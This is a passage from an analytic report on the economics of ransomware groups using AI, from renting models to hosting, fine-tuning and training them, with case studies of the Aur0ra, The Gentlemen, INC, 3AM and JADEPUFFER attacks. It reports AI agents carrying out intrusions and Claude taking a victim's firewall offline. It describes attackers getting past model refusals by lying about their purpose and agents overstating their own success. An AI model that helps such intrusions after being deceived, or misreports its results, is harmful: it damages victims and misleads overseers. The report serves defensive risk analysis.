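Here *k* measures how much a model gains from more computing, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. As *b* rises, a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same score. Ho and colleagues found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models and that *k* was about 0.168. The number of operations needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

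The range around that estimate runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The researchers could measure *k* only in three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results differed. The Llama 2 models imply that the computing needed falls fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold fall. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, which the researchers didn't have the data to test.

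Applied to the $205 million run, the central estimate gives these prices for a model of the same ability, if the price of chips stays the same:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $205 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $34 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $5.7 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $950,000 |

The last row is only a rough estimate, because a modest error in the yearly rate compounds into a large one over three years. A sixfold yearly reduction becomes 216-fold in that time, but at threefold a year, the final run would still cost $7.6 million. The table also assumes that a group could use the best methods of the time, including those that AI companies keep secret.

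### Who benefits when the price falls

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford to build a model of a given ability (the access effect), and those who could already afford one can build a better one with the same money (the performance effect). The largest developers also gain from the performance effect, so they usually reach each new ability first and keep their lead while older abilities spread to everyone else.

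On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models gained 0.55 points a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods without extra computing gave about 0.3 points a year. At these rates, a group that spent the same amount on computing every year would improve by about 0.3 points a year and fall another 0.25 behind the leaders. It would need about 22 months to make the progress that the leaders make in 12.

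The widening gap protects some potential victims more than others. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the leaders' head start gives governments and companies time to prepare, for example by finding and fixing the flaws that a new model can exploit before criminals have a similar model. A bank that updates its software promptly and uses the newest models to test its own defences gains from the delay. A school with an unpatched device on its network gains very little, because an attacker needs only a fixed level of ability to break in, and the price of reaching a fixed level keeps falling.

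Ransomware groups are unlikely to wait until they can afford to train a model, because they can get open-weight models sooner. Those models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If training costs fall sixfold a year, the $205 million run would still cost about $84 million in six months, and by then a company such as Moonshot may have published a comparable model that anyone can download.

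Training from scratch would become attractive to a criminal group only if good open-weight releases stopped, or if their developers found a reliable way to leave out the ability to attack. Even then, the group could specialise one of the last models released before the change for a small fraction of the price of training a new one.

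## Comparing group budgets with AI costs

The top ransomware operators could pay for any kind of AI except developing a new model. An average operator could afford to host an open-weight model or specialise a small one. An ordinary affiliate could afford little more than rented access.

### What each budget covers

The table compares the three budgets with the cost of each level for a year. A cost is affordable if it fits within the year's disposable surplus, affordable with strain if the members would have to give up some or all of their half of the profit, and out of reach if it exceeds the whole year's profit. The specialising costs include a year's rent for the chips that run the finished model.

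| | Cost | Top group's operator | Average group's operator | Ordinary affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus (whole profit) | – | $8.6 million ($17 million) | $570,000 ($1.1 million) | $87,000 ($175,000) |
| Renting access | Up to $22,000 | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable |
| Self-hosting | $230,000 to $600,000 | Affordable | Affordable, with strain at the very top of the range | Out of reach |
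| Specialising: one person, one narrow skill | $59,000 | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable |
| Specialising: small team | $286,000 | Affordable | Affordable | Out of reach |
| Specialising: professional project | $3.7 million to $5.7 million | Affordable | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Training from scratch | $92 million to $920 million | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The average operator can afford hosting or a small team, but paying for both would reduce the members' pay. Keeping a specialised model ahead of the free ones would cost about half a million dollars a year, nearly the whole surplus.

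Hosting may be a little cheaper than the table suggests. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $4.61 an hour for an H200 in November. Renting eight for a year would cost $323,000, or about $450,000 including a specialist on US pay.

The affiliate can afford the narrow project because the chips cost almost nothing. *RedShell* (2026) used a single gaming graphics card to specialise small models for security testing. Sarı's median rent for that card is $0.48 an hour, so a full week would cost $81. Most of the $59,000 is one person's time, and an affiliate who can't do the work would have to find somebody who can.

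*CyberFactory* (2026) used 256 GPUs to specialise a large model, with 397 billion parameters, for security work. At Sarı's median price of $3.92 an hour per GPU, 256 H100s would cost about $24,000 a day.

### If ransoms or AI prices change

| | Top group's operator | Average group's operator | Ordinary affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms halve | Surplus of $3 million. The professional project becomes a strain. | Surplus of $160,000. The small team becomes a strain, and most self-hosting is out of reach. | Surplus of $39,000. The narrow project becomes a strain. |
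| Ransoms double | Surplus of $20 million. No mark changes. | Surplus of $1.4 million. Self-hosting is affordable throughout. | Surplus of $184,000. The small team and the cheapest self-hosting become possible with strain. |
| AI costs fall for two years | The cheaper new model costs $2.6 million to $32 million, which is either affordable or out of reach. | Self-hosting a model as good as today's is easily affordable. | Self-hosting a model as good as today's is affordable without hired help. |

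Halving ransom payments cuts the average operator's surplus by almost three quarters, because wage and server costs stay the same. Small and average groups are therefore much more exposed to a fall in payments than the top groups.

The last row depends on rates that researchers have estimated only roughly. For training, it uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, or 36-fold over two years. The cheaper new model would then need $1.7 million of computing instead of $61.5 million, but its staff cost of about $30 million wouldn't automatically shrink. The project would cost $32 million if it still needed the same people, and $2.6 million if the staff shrank along with the computing. The real figure is probably in between, because a smaller run needs fewer engineers but they still need to be skilled.

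Ho and colleagues got a higher estimate, ninefold, when they followed the models with the best training methods instead of those with the best scores. Using the low end of their range for the sixfold figure would not change any of the marks for training.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year, based on models released up to November 2025. For open-weight models alone, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the price fell about threefold a year. Threefold is the safer rate for a group that rents chips, because rents have recently gone up. At that rate, the yearly chip bill for hosting would fall from $482,000 to about $54,000 in two years. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics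 card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Hardware might add to the savings for groups that buy chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) found that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. But the median rent Sarı reports for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026.

Groups that rent AI benefit directly when AI companies cut their prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% this summer. Price cuts help groups that specialise a model the least, since wages make up $188,000 of the small team's budget.

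All these savings apply to a fixed level of ability, but the best models get more expensive every year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training them rises 3.5-fold annually, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running them rises three- to eighteenfold.

### The break-even for a $1 million project

Suppose an operator spends $1 million on AI, about what it would cost to run the small team for two years with retraining. The number of extra ransoms that would pay for it is:

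**Payments needed = cost ÷ (ransom × share kept)**

FinCEN reported a median ransomware payment of $155,257 for 2024, so an operator's 20% share is $31,051. The operator therefore needs about 32 extra payments. At the 2025 payment rate of 28%, the group has to attack about 115 extra victims.

| Assumption | Extra payments | Extra victims |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps 20% of the median payment, and 28% of victims pay | 32 | 115 |
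| The same, after a 15% cash-out loss | 38 | 135 |
| Operator keeps 10% | 64 | 230 |
| 48% of victims pay | 32 | 67 |
| Chainalysis's median of $59,556 | 84 | 300 |
| FinCEN's average of $497,000 per incident | 10 | 36 |
| Affiliate keeps 80% of the median payment | 8 | 29 |

The 48% comes from Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) and covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted. Groups that only steal data get paid much less often. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts their payment rate at 15% in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. At that rate, a group would need about 215 victims to get 32 payments.

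Bitdefender's count of attacks in the first half of 2026 works out to about 110 a year for each of 85 groups, so an average group would have to roughly double its attacks to find 115 extra victims.

The number of extra payments needed also depends heavily on whom a group attacks. FinCEN's median payment for the Phobos ransomware was $32,500, so a group would need 154 extra payments, and FinCEN's data contain only 202 Phobos incidents in three years. For Hive, with a median of $411,283, 12 payments would be enough.

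An operator who keeps 20% of each ransom needs $5 million in extra ransoms to earn back a $1 million investment. The size of the ransoms changes how many attacks that takes, but not the total. The $5 million is less than 4% of what the top group collects in a year and 52% of what the average group collects. Both groups could raise the $1 million, but the investment is a small risk for the top group and a large one for the average group.

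The average group also has less than a year. If specialising doubles the length of task a model can handle, free models catch up in 4.7 months. The average group normally collects about $3.8 million in that time but would have to collect $8.8 million, more than twice as much. The top group would have to collect about 10% more than usual.

### Affording AI and gaining from it

The affordability marks don't show whether AI would bring in any of these extra ransoms. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) offers a simple formula for what an attack is worth:

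**value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit**

AI that finds flaws mainly reduces the cost at the end of the formula. That cost is already low for most ransomware groups, because brokers sell access to a company for $439 on average. Saving that on every attack would hardly matter to a group that collects $155,000 from a typical payer. A significant gain has to come from larger ransoms or more victims who pay.

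In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help ransomware groups that attack small and medium-sized companies. Experts who expected little change in ransoms said that groups already base their demands on company size and that a larger demand can put the victim out of business. Others thought AI could help attackers find more damaging data or make nastier threats.

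The experts also disagreed about whether AI would increase the number of attacks. AI could take over the slowest technical work, which would let each affiliate attack more companies. But more attacks attract more police attention, and some experts doubted that groups would want that. They also discussed the idea that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a ransomware service to accept you. LockBit, for instance, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

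Murray and colleagues then used AI models as simulated experts to cover more kinds of attack. The models' estimates suggested many more successful attacks on small companies and only a modest rise for large ones. This is fairly weak evidence, since the estimates were often far more cautious than those of the human experts, and the "current" AI in the exercise dates from late 2025. If the estimates are right, the extra victims would mostly pay small ransoms, so the break-even would be closer to the 84 payments in the table than to the 10.

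*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) argues that small companies can still be worth attacking because automation removes the skilled labour that made them unprofitable targets. Its research prototype used about $0.70 of AI per test run. The argument may well be right, but it favours groups that use cheap AI, since a group paying $0.70 a run has no need for a million-dollar model.

A better model might pay for itself in attacks on large companies. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market split between cheap attacks on many mid-sized companies and expensive ones on selected large companies. But the largest payments don't always go to the most skilled hackers. Coveware's average payment nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, largely because the Silent Ransom Group got large payments from law firms. The group mostly talked its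 way in over the phone, and in some cases its members walked into offices pretending to be IT staff. An AI that finds software flaws would have helped little with these attacks.

Operators can afford AI, but affiliates would get most of the profit from it. If AI brought in an extra $1 million in ransoms, an operator taking 20% would get $200,000 and the affiliates would get $800,000. Affiliates therefore have more reason to invest, but most can't afford to. An operator could charge them separately for the AI. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites Nathaniel Jones of Darktrace, who notes that ransomware services can already earn money from subscriptions. But affiliates can switch to another service, and one that charged extra for AI would have to offer something clearly better than a free model.

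### What money alone doesn't buy

A skilled researcher who joins a ransomware group risks arrest and can't put the work on a CV. Other rich groups besides Black Basta have struggled to hire. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* described top groups as short of talent even after the record year of 2023. AI coding tools may have eased the shortage since then, particularly for ordinary programming.

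A group that wants eight chips can choose from dozens of companies, but the smaller of the two new models would need 3,200 H100s for 90 days. Sarı found that on 5 November sellers marked only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings as available. A seller may have many chips or very few, so these percentages don't measure how many chips were available. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis described a rush for GPUs among AI companies and well-funded start-ups. A cloud company with buyers like that has little reason to rent thousands of chips to an unknown firm that can't explain where its money came from. The surplus of servers that The Information has recently described could make sellers less selective about customers.

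A long project is also hard to keep secret. Police have already disrupted the two highest earners in FinCEN's data, BlackCat and LockBit. An AI project would give investigators more to find, such as rental contracts and payments to people outside the gang, and would create more people who could inform on the leaders. The US government's $10 million reward in the Black Basta case is about 70 years' pay for a computer research scientist at the US median. A project would probably stay secret with a small team working for six months, but not with a few hundred people working for two years.

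A top operator would have to save its entire profit for more than five years to buy the smaller new model. Few groups last that long, and whoever holds the savings may leave with the money, as Conti's boss did.

### Nine-figure fortunes and free models

The best argument that ransomware could pay for a group's own model is that two people may already have had the money. LockBit's administrator, with an alleged $100 million, and Conti's boss, with about $95 million, could each have paid the $92 million for the smaller new model. Conti's 2021 surplus, which may have been as much as $70 million, would have covered a dozen professional projects to specialise a model. If costs keep falling at the estimated rate, a fortune a tenth the size of those two could pay for the smaller new model in a few years.

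But hardly anyone else in ransomware has such a fortune, and a rich leader would be spending his own money. He could retire on it instead of funding a project that might fail and would give the police more ways to find him.

The more serious objection is that the $92 million would buy a worse model than he could download for free. It would have used only about two and a half times as much computing as DeepSeek's two-year-old V3, and a team of newcomers would probably waste much of the difference. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro already matches a strong closed model from June in attack tests. Gundlach and colleagues also found, in general tests in November 2025, that open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models led only among the most capable. Free models are therefore strongest in the price range of a group with a limited budget.

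For now, the argument against criminal groups funding their own AI is much stronger for training a model from scratch than for hosting one, where it barely applies. The average operator can pay to host a model that no AI company can switch off, because somebody else has already paid to train it. Specialising a model is harder to judge. The top groups can easily afford it and need only a small rise in income to earn the money back, so a group that found a skill missing from the free models would have good reason to try.

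### Other criminals with more money

Some other criminals have far more to spend. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That was 59% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year and more than twice the ransoms Chainalysis counted. The theft from the exchange Bybit alone brought in $1.4 billion. The tracing company TRM Labs estimates that the hackers stole another $577 million in the first four months of 2026, all in two attacks, and have stolen more than $6 billion since 2017, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026).

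The money also goes to one government, which doesn't have to pay affiliates 80% of it. Before laundering costs, the 2025 thefts would cover 21 of the smaller new models or two of the larger ones. A state can also order its researchers to work on a project and doesn't need to hide them from its own police. Sanctions would make it hard to get thousands of advanced chips, and the government has other uses for the money. But North Korea is still much more likely than a ransomware group to pay for its own offensive model with stolen cryptocurrency.

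The largest totals for illicit cryptocurrency are less useful for this comparison. Much of that money belongs to countries and companies under sanctions that use cryptocurrency to make payments, so it isn't profit that a criminal could invest. Gizmodo's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports Chainalysis's estimate, and Transparency International U.S. (2026) cites one of $158 billion from TRM Labs. Ransoms were about 0.5% of either total.

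Scams are a closer match, because the money comes from victims and much of it ends up with organised groups. Matishak reported in The Record that losses to cyber fraud in the FBI's complaint figures came to $17.6 billion, more than 20 times the ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide. The figure doesn't show how many gangs shared the money, but a group that took 1% of it would collect $176 million a year, more than BlackCat averaged over the three years in FinCEN's data.

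## How ransomware groups have used AI so far

Ransomware groups have mostly rented AI. In the attacks where investigators could identify the models, attackers used them through commercial services, and people still chose the victims. The Gentlemen group discussed hosting a model to sort stolen data but doesn't seem to have done it. No ransomware group is publicly known to have trained a model or specialised an existing one.

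### Aur0ra's coding agents

Aur0ra, also spelled Aurora, is an apparently Russian-speaking group that appeared in April 2026. Its members used Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX owns, whose agent can write code, run commands and check the results. They gave the agent stolen logins and sent it into companies' networks.

In late August, Sophos recovered files from Cursor, an AI coding tool, that record the attackers' instructions to AI agents. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the attackers gave the agents a way into the network, a target and an objective. The agents mapped the network, searched shared folders and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little direction. In some networks they gained control of the domain, the system that manages everyone's accounts and computers. The ransomware group Aur0ra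 later named three of those victims on its leak site.

People still broke in and launched the ransomware, and they corrected the agents' work. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less likely to be detected.

AI seems to have been less effective in an earlier set of attacks. Gambit Security studied ten victims that Aur0ra attacked between 8 April and 26 May, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Cursor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) reports that most of the commands failed at the first attempt. Some worked after several rounds of changes, but others never did, and the attacker got back only a list of what the agent had tried.

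Better models might explain the difference, but so might the companies' different methods. Gambit counted failed commands, while Sophos described the agents' final outcomes. An agent that fails five times and then gets in would look unsuccessful by Gambit's measure but successful by Sophos's.

Sophos found that the group used almost only Anthropic's models at first, then added Cursor's own model and others from xAI and Moonshot. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi models, but a group that uses one through Cursor is still renting access to it.

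AI also helped a ransomware operator build tools. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company found about a dozen AI agents writing malware and testing it against three companies' security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and the operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. The operator was probably part of the Aur0ra group, since Sophos has high confidence that Aur0ra's operators used AI to test their tools against security products.

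The agents reported that almost all the modules worked after several rounds of testing. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* found that the test records don't necessarily support this. Sophos' analysts concluded that people drove the process and that AI mostly coordinated the work and helped with experiments.

At least one of Aur0ra's victims paid a ransom. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* studies a directory that an Aur0ra affiliate left open to the internet. The affiliate attacked more than twenty organisations between April and July 2026. CloudSEK recovered keys from the ransomware, used them to look into past negotiations, and traced a payment with TRM Labs. This shows that a group that uses AI can collect ransoms, but not that AI was the reason it succeeded.

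### Affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen

On 20 October, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) described an AI-driven operation run by affiliates of those two ransomware services. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company had found seven exposed servers holding AI chats, stolen logins and 46 builds of the encryption program.

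The 8,257 messages came from 133 sessions, an average of about 62 per session. A person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while the AI carried out the intrusion. The Hacker News reports that the attackers used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They also had AI keep records of victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each attack.

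The 133 sessions probably cost very little. If each had used 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed in its long attack tests, together they would have cost about $6,000 at GLM-5.2's price or $11,000 at Opus's. An ordinary affiliate with $87,000 a year to invest could easily pay that.

Victims' carelessness contributed a lot to the attackers' success. At one company, a single reused password gave access to the VPN, servers, backups and security management software. The attackers' logs show mixed results against the stronger security products.

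Another suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in intrusions at six organisations in late June. Gambit links the attacker to the group with medium confidence, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. The attacker had access to the systems and used Claude to work out what was valuable. At one company he had Claude rank the databases by importance, and it picked out the client files and the database the business was running on. Claude then copied two databases at his request, and he took one.

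Claude also made mistakes that could have given him away. At an Australian energy utility it changed a firewall's settings, and the firewall went offline. It left text on victims' systems that described the attack.

In one of the six intrusions, Claude refused to continue when it recognised a live system whose owner hadn't clearly given permission. Attackers in several of these cases got past refusals by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Refusals therefore slowed attackers down but gave them little reason to stop using commercial models.

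Cybernews, a security news site, found a third operation on a server belonging to an affiliate of The Gentlemen. It targeted GitLab, where companies store their software code. *AI-Driven Ransomware Operation Uncovered*, an article from it-daily, describes the operation as almost fully AI-driven.

The Gentlemen may appear so often because its administrator encourages AI, or because it is large. KELA attributed about 10% of all claimed victims in early 2026 to the group, so investigators would often come across its affiliates even if those affiliates used AI no more than anyone else.

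### The Gentlemen's plan to host a model

The Gentlemen's leaked chats contain the clearest evidence of interest in self-hosting. They run from 7 November 2025 to 30 April 2026, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026). The administrator, zeta88, wrote that he had built the service's control panel in three days with AI, but warned that a person still has to understand and correct the code. He liked Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. He also told affiliates to look up technical questions with AI instead of asking him.

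A member called qbit recommended an altered version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.5, which he said never refused a request. Another member, Protagor, suggested renting GPUs and using Qwen 3.5 to search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files for login pages and ways into other systems.

Protagor said of setting this up, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." Check Point Research concluded that the idea apparently never got past discussion.

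The Gentlemen already had the hardware to run a modest model of its own. A member called quant had a password-guessing machine with an RTX 5090, one of the most powerful consumer graphics cards. The altered Qwen model has 35 billion parameters, and the card can run a compressed copy of a model that size. The obstacle was not money, but that nobody in the conversation knew how to use the hardware for this job or cared enough to learn.

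Sorting stolen files is probably the best reason for a ransomware group to host its own model. A hundred gigabytes of plain text is about 25 billion tokens, at four characters each. Having GLM-5.3 read it all once at the metered price would cost $35,000, nearly as much as renting eight H200s for a month. Most stolen files aren't plain text, so the actual bill would be lower. But a provider would see a customer uploading another company's payroll and contracts, a risk the group avoids by running its own model.

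The work could also raise income, because a victim has more reason to pay when the attackers know exactly what they hold.

Ransom-ISAC, which shares information about ransomware, traces the leak of the chats to a breach at the hosting company 4VPS. The Gentlemen confirmed that the breach had compromised part of the group's systems. A group that ran a model on rented chips would be out of the AI companies' reach, but a similar breach could expose its prompts and stolen files.

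### Why the altered model doesn't count as specialising

The altered Qwen model is the closest to a specialised model in any of these cases, but The Gentlemen didn't make it. Its makers had changed it to refuse fewer requests rather than training it to attack better, so its skills are roughly those of the original.

Cost alone doesn't easily explain the lack of known cases, since even an average operator could pay a small team to specialise a model. The simplest explanation is that ransomware groups don't need specialised models, because the ones they rent can already do what they have wanted, and most of the victims had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without special training.

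### 3AM, JADEPUFFER and Rhysida

Investigators can sometimes tell that an attacker used AI but not whose AI it was. Baciu investigated a 3AM ransomware affiliate who broke into a British school and then reached other schools connected to it. The evidence for AI is mostly the timing of the attacker's commands. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it 41 seconds later, changed it after another 49 seconds and replaced it with a completely different approach 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer to write a new command than to edit an old one.

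Across nine retries, the gaps ranged from 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of the size of the change, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. One command also contacted the school's backup software in a way that didn't match the maker's manual, a typical mistake for a model writing from memory.

An attacker with prepared scripts could also move quickly, but the mistakes and numbered revisions make AI the better explanation. Baciu could not tell which model the attacker used or where it ran. A person might have been copying text between a chatbot and the victim's computer.

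JADEPUFFER seems to have needed less human help. Sysdig called its first attack, in the summer of 2026, the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. JADEPUFFER got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then attacked the victim's main database. The AI retried failed steps with adjusted settings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*.

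In July, JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server with ransomware designed to destroy AI models, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. Sysdig estimated that retraining a lost model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. When the ransomware failed to download, the agent kept writing scripts until one worked, producing six in five minutes and 24 seconds. This averages 54 seconds each, well within the range Baciu measured in the 3AM attack.

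JADEPUFFER is poor evidence about ransomware groups, though. Unlike most ransomware services, it had no leak site, and its ransomware couldn't copy data. A person presumably still set up the agent and would have collected any payment. Sysdig also saw the attack from the victim's side, which makes it hard to tell whether the model was rented or self-hosted.

The Rhysida case, which Marchive reported on 30 November, also involves an affiliate. That makes at least five ransomware brands whose members have used AI in attacks: Aur0ra, INC, The Gentlemen, 3AM and Rhysida. Chainalysis cited counts of up to 85 active extortion groups in 2025, so the known cases cover about 6% of them, though the true share is almost certainly higher.

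### Criminal AI services

Criminals who don't want to deal with an AI company can buy AI from other criminals. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that most of these sellers haven't built their own model. They put a new interface on a commercial model, resell stolen accounts or offer a modified or fine-tuned open-weight model.

WormGPT is the best-known AI tool sold to criminals. Its creator shut it down in August 2023, after heavy press coverage. Later sellers reused the name for products that share no code with the original, and some of those products pass requests to commercial models such as Grok. Their buyers are renting access to a commercial model through an unreliable middleman. If the AI company closes the seller's account, all of the seller's customers lose access at once.

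| Product | Typical price, according to Rapid7 |
|---|---|
| Basic chatbots, often on the messaging app Telegram | A few dozen dollars for entry-level membership |
| FraudGPT, at its launch in 2023 | A few hundred dollars a month |
| Professional systems | Thousands of dollars |

Rapid7 warns that the prices change quickly and that many of the cheap products are short-lived or scams. At the top of the market, some sellers claim to host their own models so that they depend less on AI companies. Buyers can't easily check these claims, but if a seller did host its own model, no AI company could cut off access to it, as one could with Claude or ChatGPT.

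Criminals with little money still usually use free tools and stolen accounts. Between 5 April and 23 May, a criminal operation called Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and logins from 1,742 computers, according to Help Net Security. Some of the keys and logins gave access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini.

The cheap services seem to matter more to fraudsters than to ransomware groups. According to Rapid7, most buyers of FraudGPT use it for fake web pages, phishing messages and scam scripts. Aur0ra and the affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen instead used ordinary commercial models, which are stronger than most of those sold on the criminal market.

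### AI in "84% of ransomware attacks"

Semperis, a security company, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, and 84% of the ransomware victims among them reported that the attackers had used AI. CBS News covered the survey in October under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The headline might suggest that someone examined a sample of attacks to see how many involved AI, but the figure is based only on victims' reports.

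It is hard for victims to tell whether attackers used AI. Bitdefender had the commands from the 3AM attack but still had to infer AI's role from gaps of less than two minutes between them. An IT manager may reasonably suspect AI after seeing a well-written phishing email, but a fluent criminal could have written it.

Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), based on a different question from the Semperis survey, found that 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint surveyed 953 security professionals in twelve countries, according to CISO Community (2026). Semperis and Proofpoint both sell protection against attacks, so they have some interest in high numbers.

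The 84% may still be roughly right if it includes any use of AI, such as translating a ransom note or checking a list of email addresses, as Black Basta's members did with ChatGPT. But it would then be weak evidence of how many groups use AI agents inside their victims' networks.

### What leaks and exposed servers leave out

| Case | Where the evidence came from | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
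| The Gentlemen's chats | About 44 megabytes of a leak of roughly 16 gigabytes | What the rest contains, and what the group has done since April |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Seven exposed servers | How many other affiliates work this way |
| Aur0ra | An exposed directory and files from Cursor | Whether the attacks would have succeeded without AI |
| 3AM | Commands on the victims' computers | Which model the attacker used, and where it ran |
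| JADEPUFFER | Attacks that Sysdig captured | What people did before and after |

Check Point Research worked from less than 0.3% of The Gentlemen's leaked data, and the available chats can be interpreted in different ways. Check Point considers it clear that the group used AI to write code. Sophos describes only a potential use of AI, mainly DeepSeek, in the group's operations and says the exact use is unclear.

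There are also fewer cases than reports. Gambit and CloudSEK published separate studies of Aur0ra that apparently draw on the same exposed directory.

Exposed servers reveal only the attackers who failed to secure them, and a group skilled enough to host a model may also be skilled enough to secure its server. Groups that rent AI models also leave records with AI companies and coding tools, while a group that hosts its own model keeps all the records itself. The lack of known self-hosting cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but a large project would probably come to light eventually because police seize servers and members leak chats.

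AI agents' own reports are also unreliable. In Sophos' malware-testing case, the agents reported far more success than the records support. An investigator who finds only an agent's summary of an attack may repeat its exaggerations.

### Do criminals innovate only when profits shrink?

Lyne and MacColl think criminals keep using a method until it stops making money. If they are right, AI agents should remain uncommon in ransomware as long as current methods are still profitable.

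Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025 while total payments stayed about the same, so the average claimed attack brought in about a third less. An affiliate earning less per attack has good reason to want cheaper and faster attacks. This could help explain why agents spread from brand to brand in the autumn 2026 cases while total payments were roughly flat, and why The Gentlemen took up AI while it was growing quickly.

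The attackers' use of AI also fits the argument. Sophos (2026) found that AI has mainly sped up attacks so far, and that attackers still have to get in, move through the network and take the data out. Baciu found nothing new in the 3AM attacker's tools. These groups used AI to do familiar work with less labour, and none changed its business model.

The argument is weaker for rented AI, because an affiliate doesn't need a crisis to try an $18 subscription. Other criminals have already gone further than the ransomware groups. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a card thief whose agents attack online shops almost unattended. Between 10 and 15 September, the agents launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. At $25 a target, the attacks cost about $2,600, or just under $100 for each company compromised.

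Ransomware affiliates may hold back from using AI agents because a mistake could lose them more money than it would lose a card thief. A card thief whose agent breaks one shop's website has hundreds of others to try. An affiliate who has spent days inside a large company could lose a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars if an agent took down a firewall and alerted the staff.

Lyne and MacColl's argument is most convincing for the expensive levels. A group that is doing well with rented AI has little reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on hosting or specialising a model. That might change if AI companies became much better at catching criminals, or if a rival began to win the larger ransoms with its own model.

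### Will the stronger groups host their own models?

In the cases so far, Aur0ra and the affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen ran their agents on commercial services. The Gentlemen planned to host models itself, but apparently never did. These cases don't support the forecast by SentinelOne, a security company, that the stronger ransomware crews will move to self-hosted models.

Two developments make the forecast more plausible for 2027. Aur0ra had already added Moonshot's models to those it rented, and a group used to them could switch to running its own copy without learning a new model. Until recently, switching would also have meant using weaker AI, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in AISI's attack tests suggest that the gap is now much smaller.

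The forecast is probably right about sorting stolen data, where a modest model is good enough and privacy matters most. For the attacks themselves, groups will probably keep renting models as long as they can replace a closed account within minutes.

The first to host a strong model for ransomware may be a supplier rather than a ransomware group. SOCRadar found that the operator behind the INC and Gentlemen servers also provided infrastructure to other partners. A supplier like that could split the $230,000 to $600,000 yearly cost of hosting among its customers. If five groups shared it equally, each would pay $46,000 to $120,000, less than half of an average ransomware operator's yearly surplus.

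## Reducing what victims pay

An average ransomware group could no longer host its own AI model if it lost a little over half of its ransoms. A top group would have to lose about three-quarters. Britain's payment ban, announced in December 2026, might remove 5% of the world's ransoms, on fairly generous assumptions.

### How many victims pay

The ransomware payment rate reported by Chainalysis fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing. The last drop is so steep that the counting method probably explains part of it.

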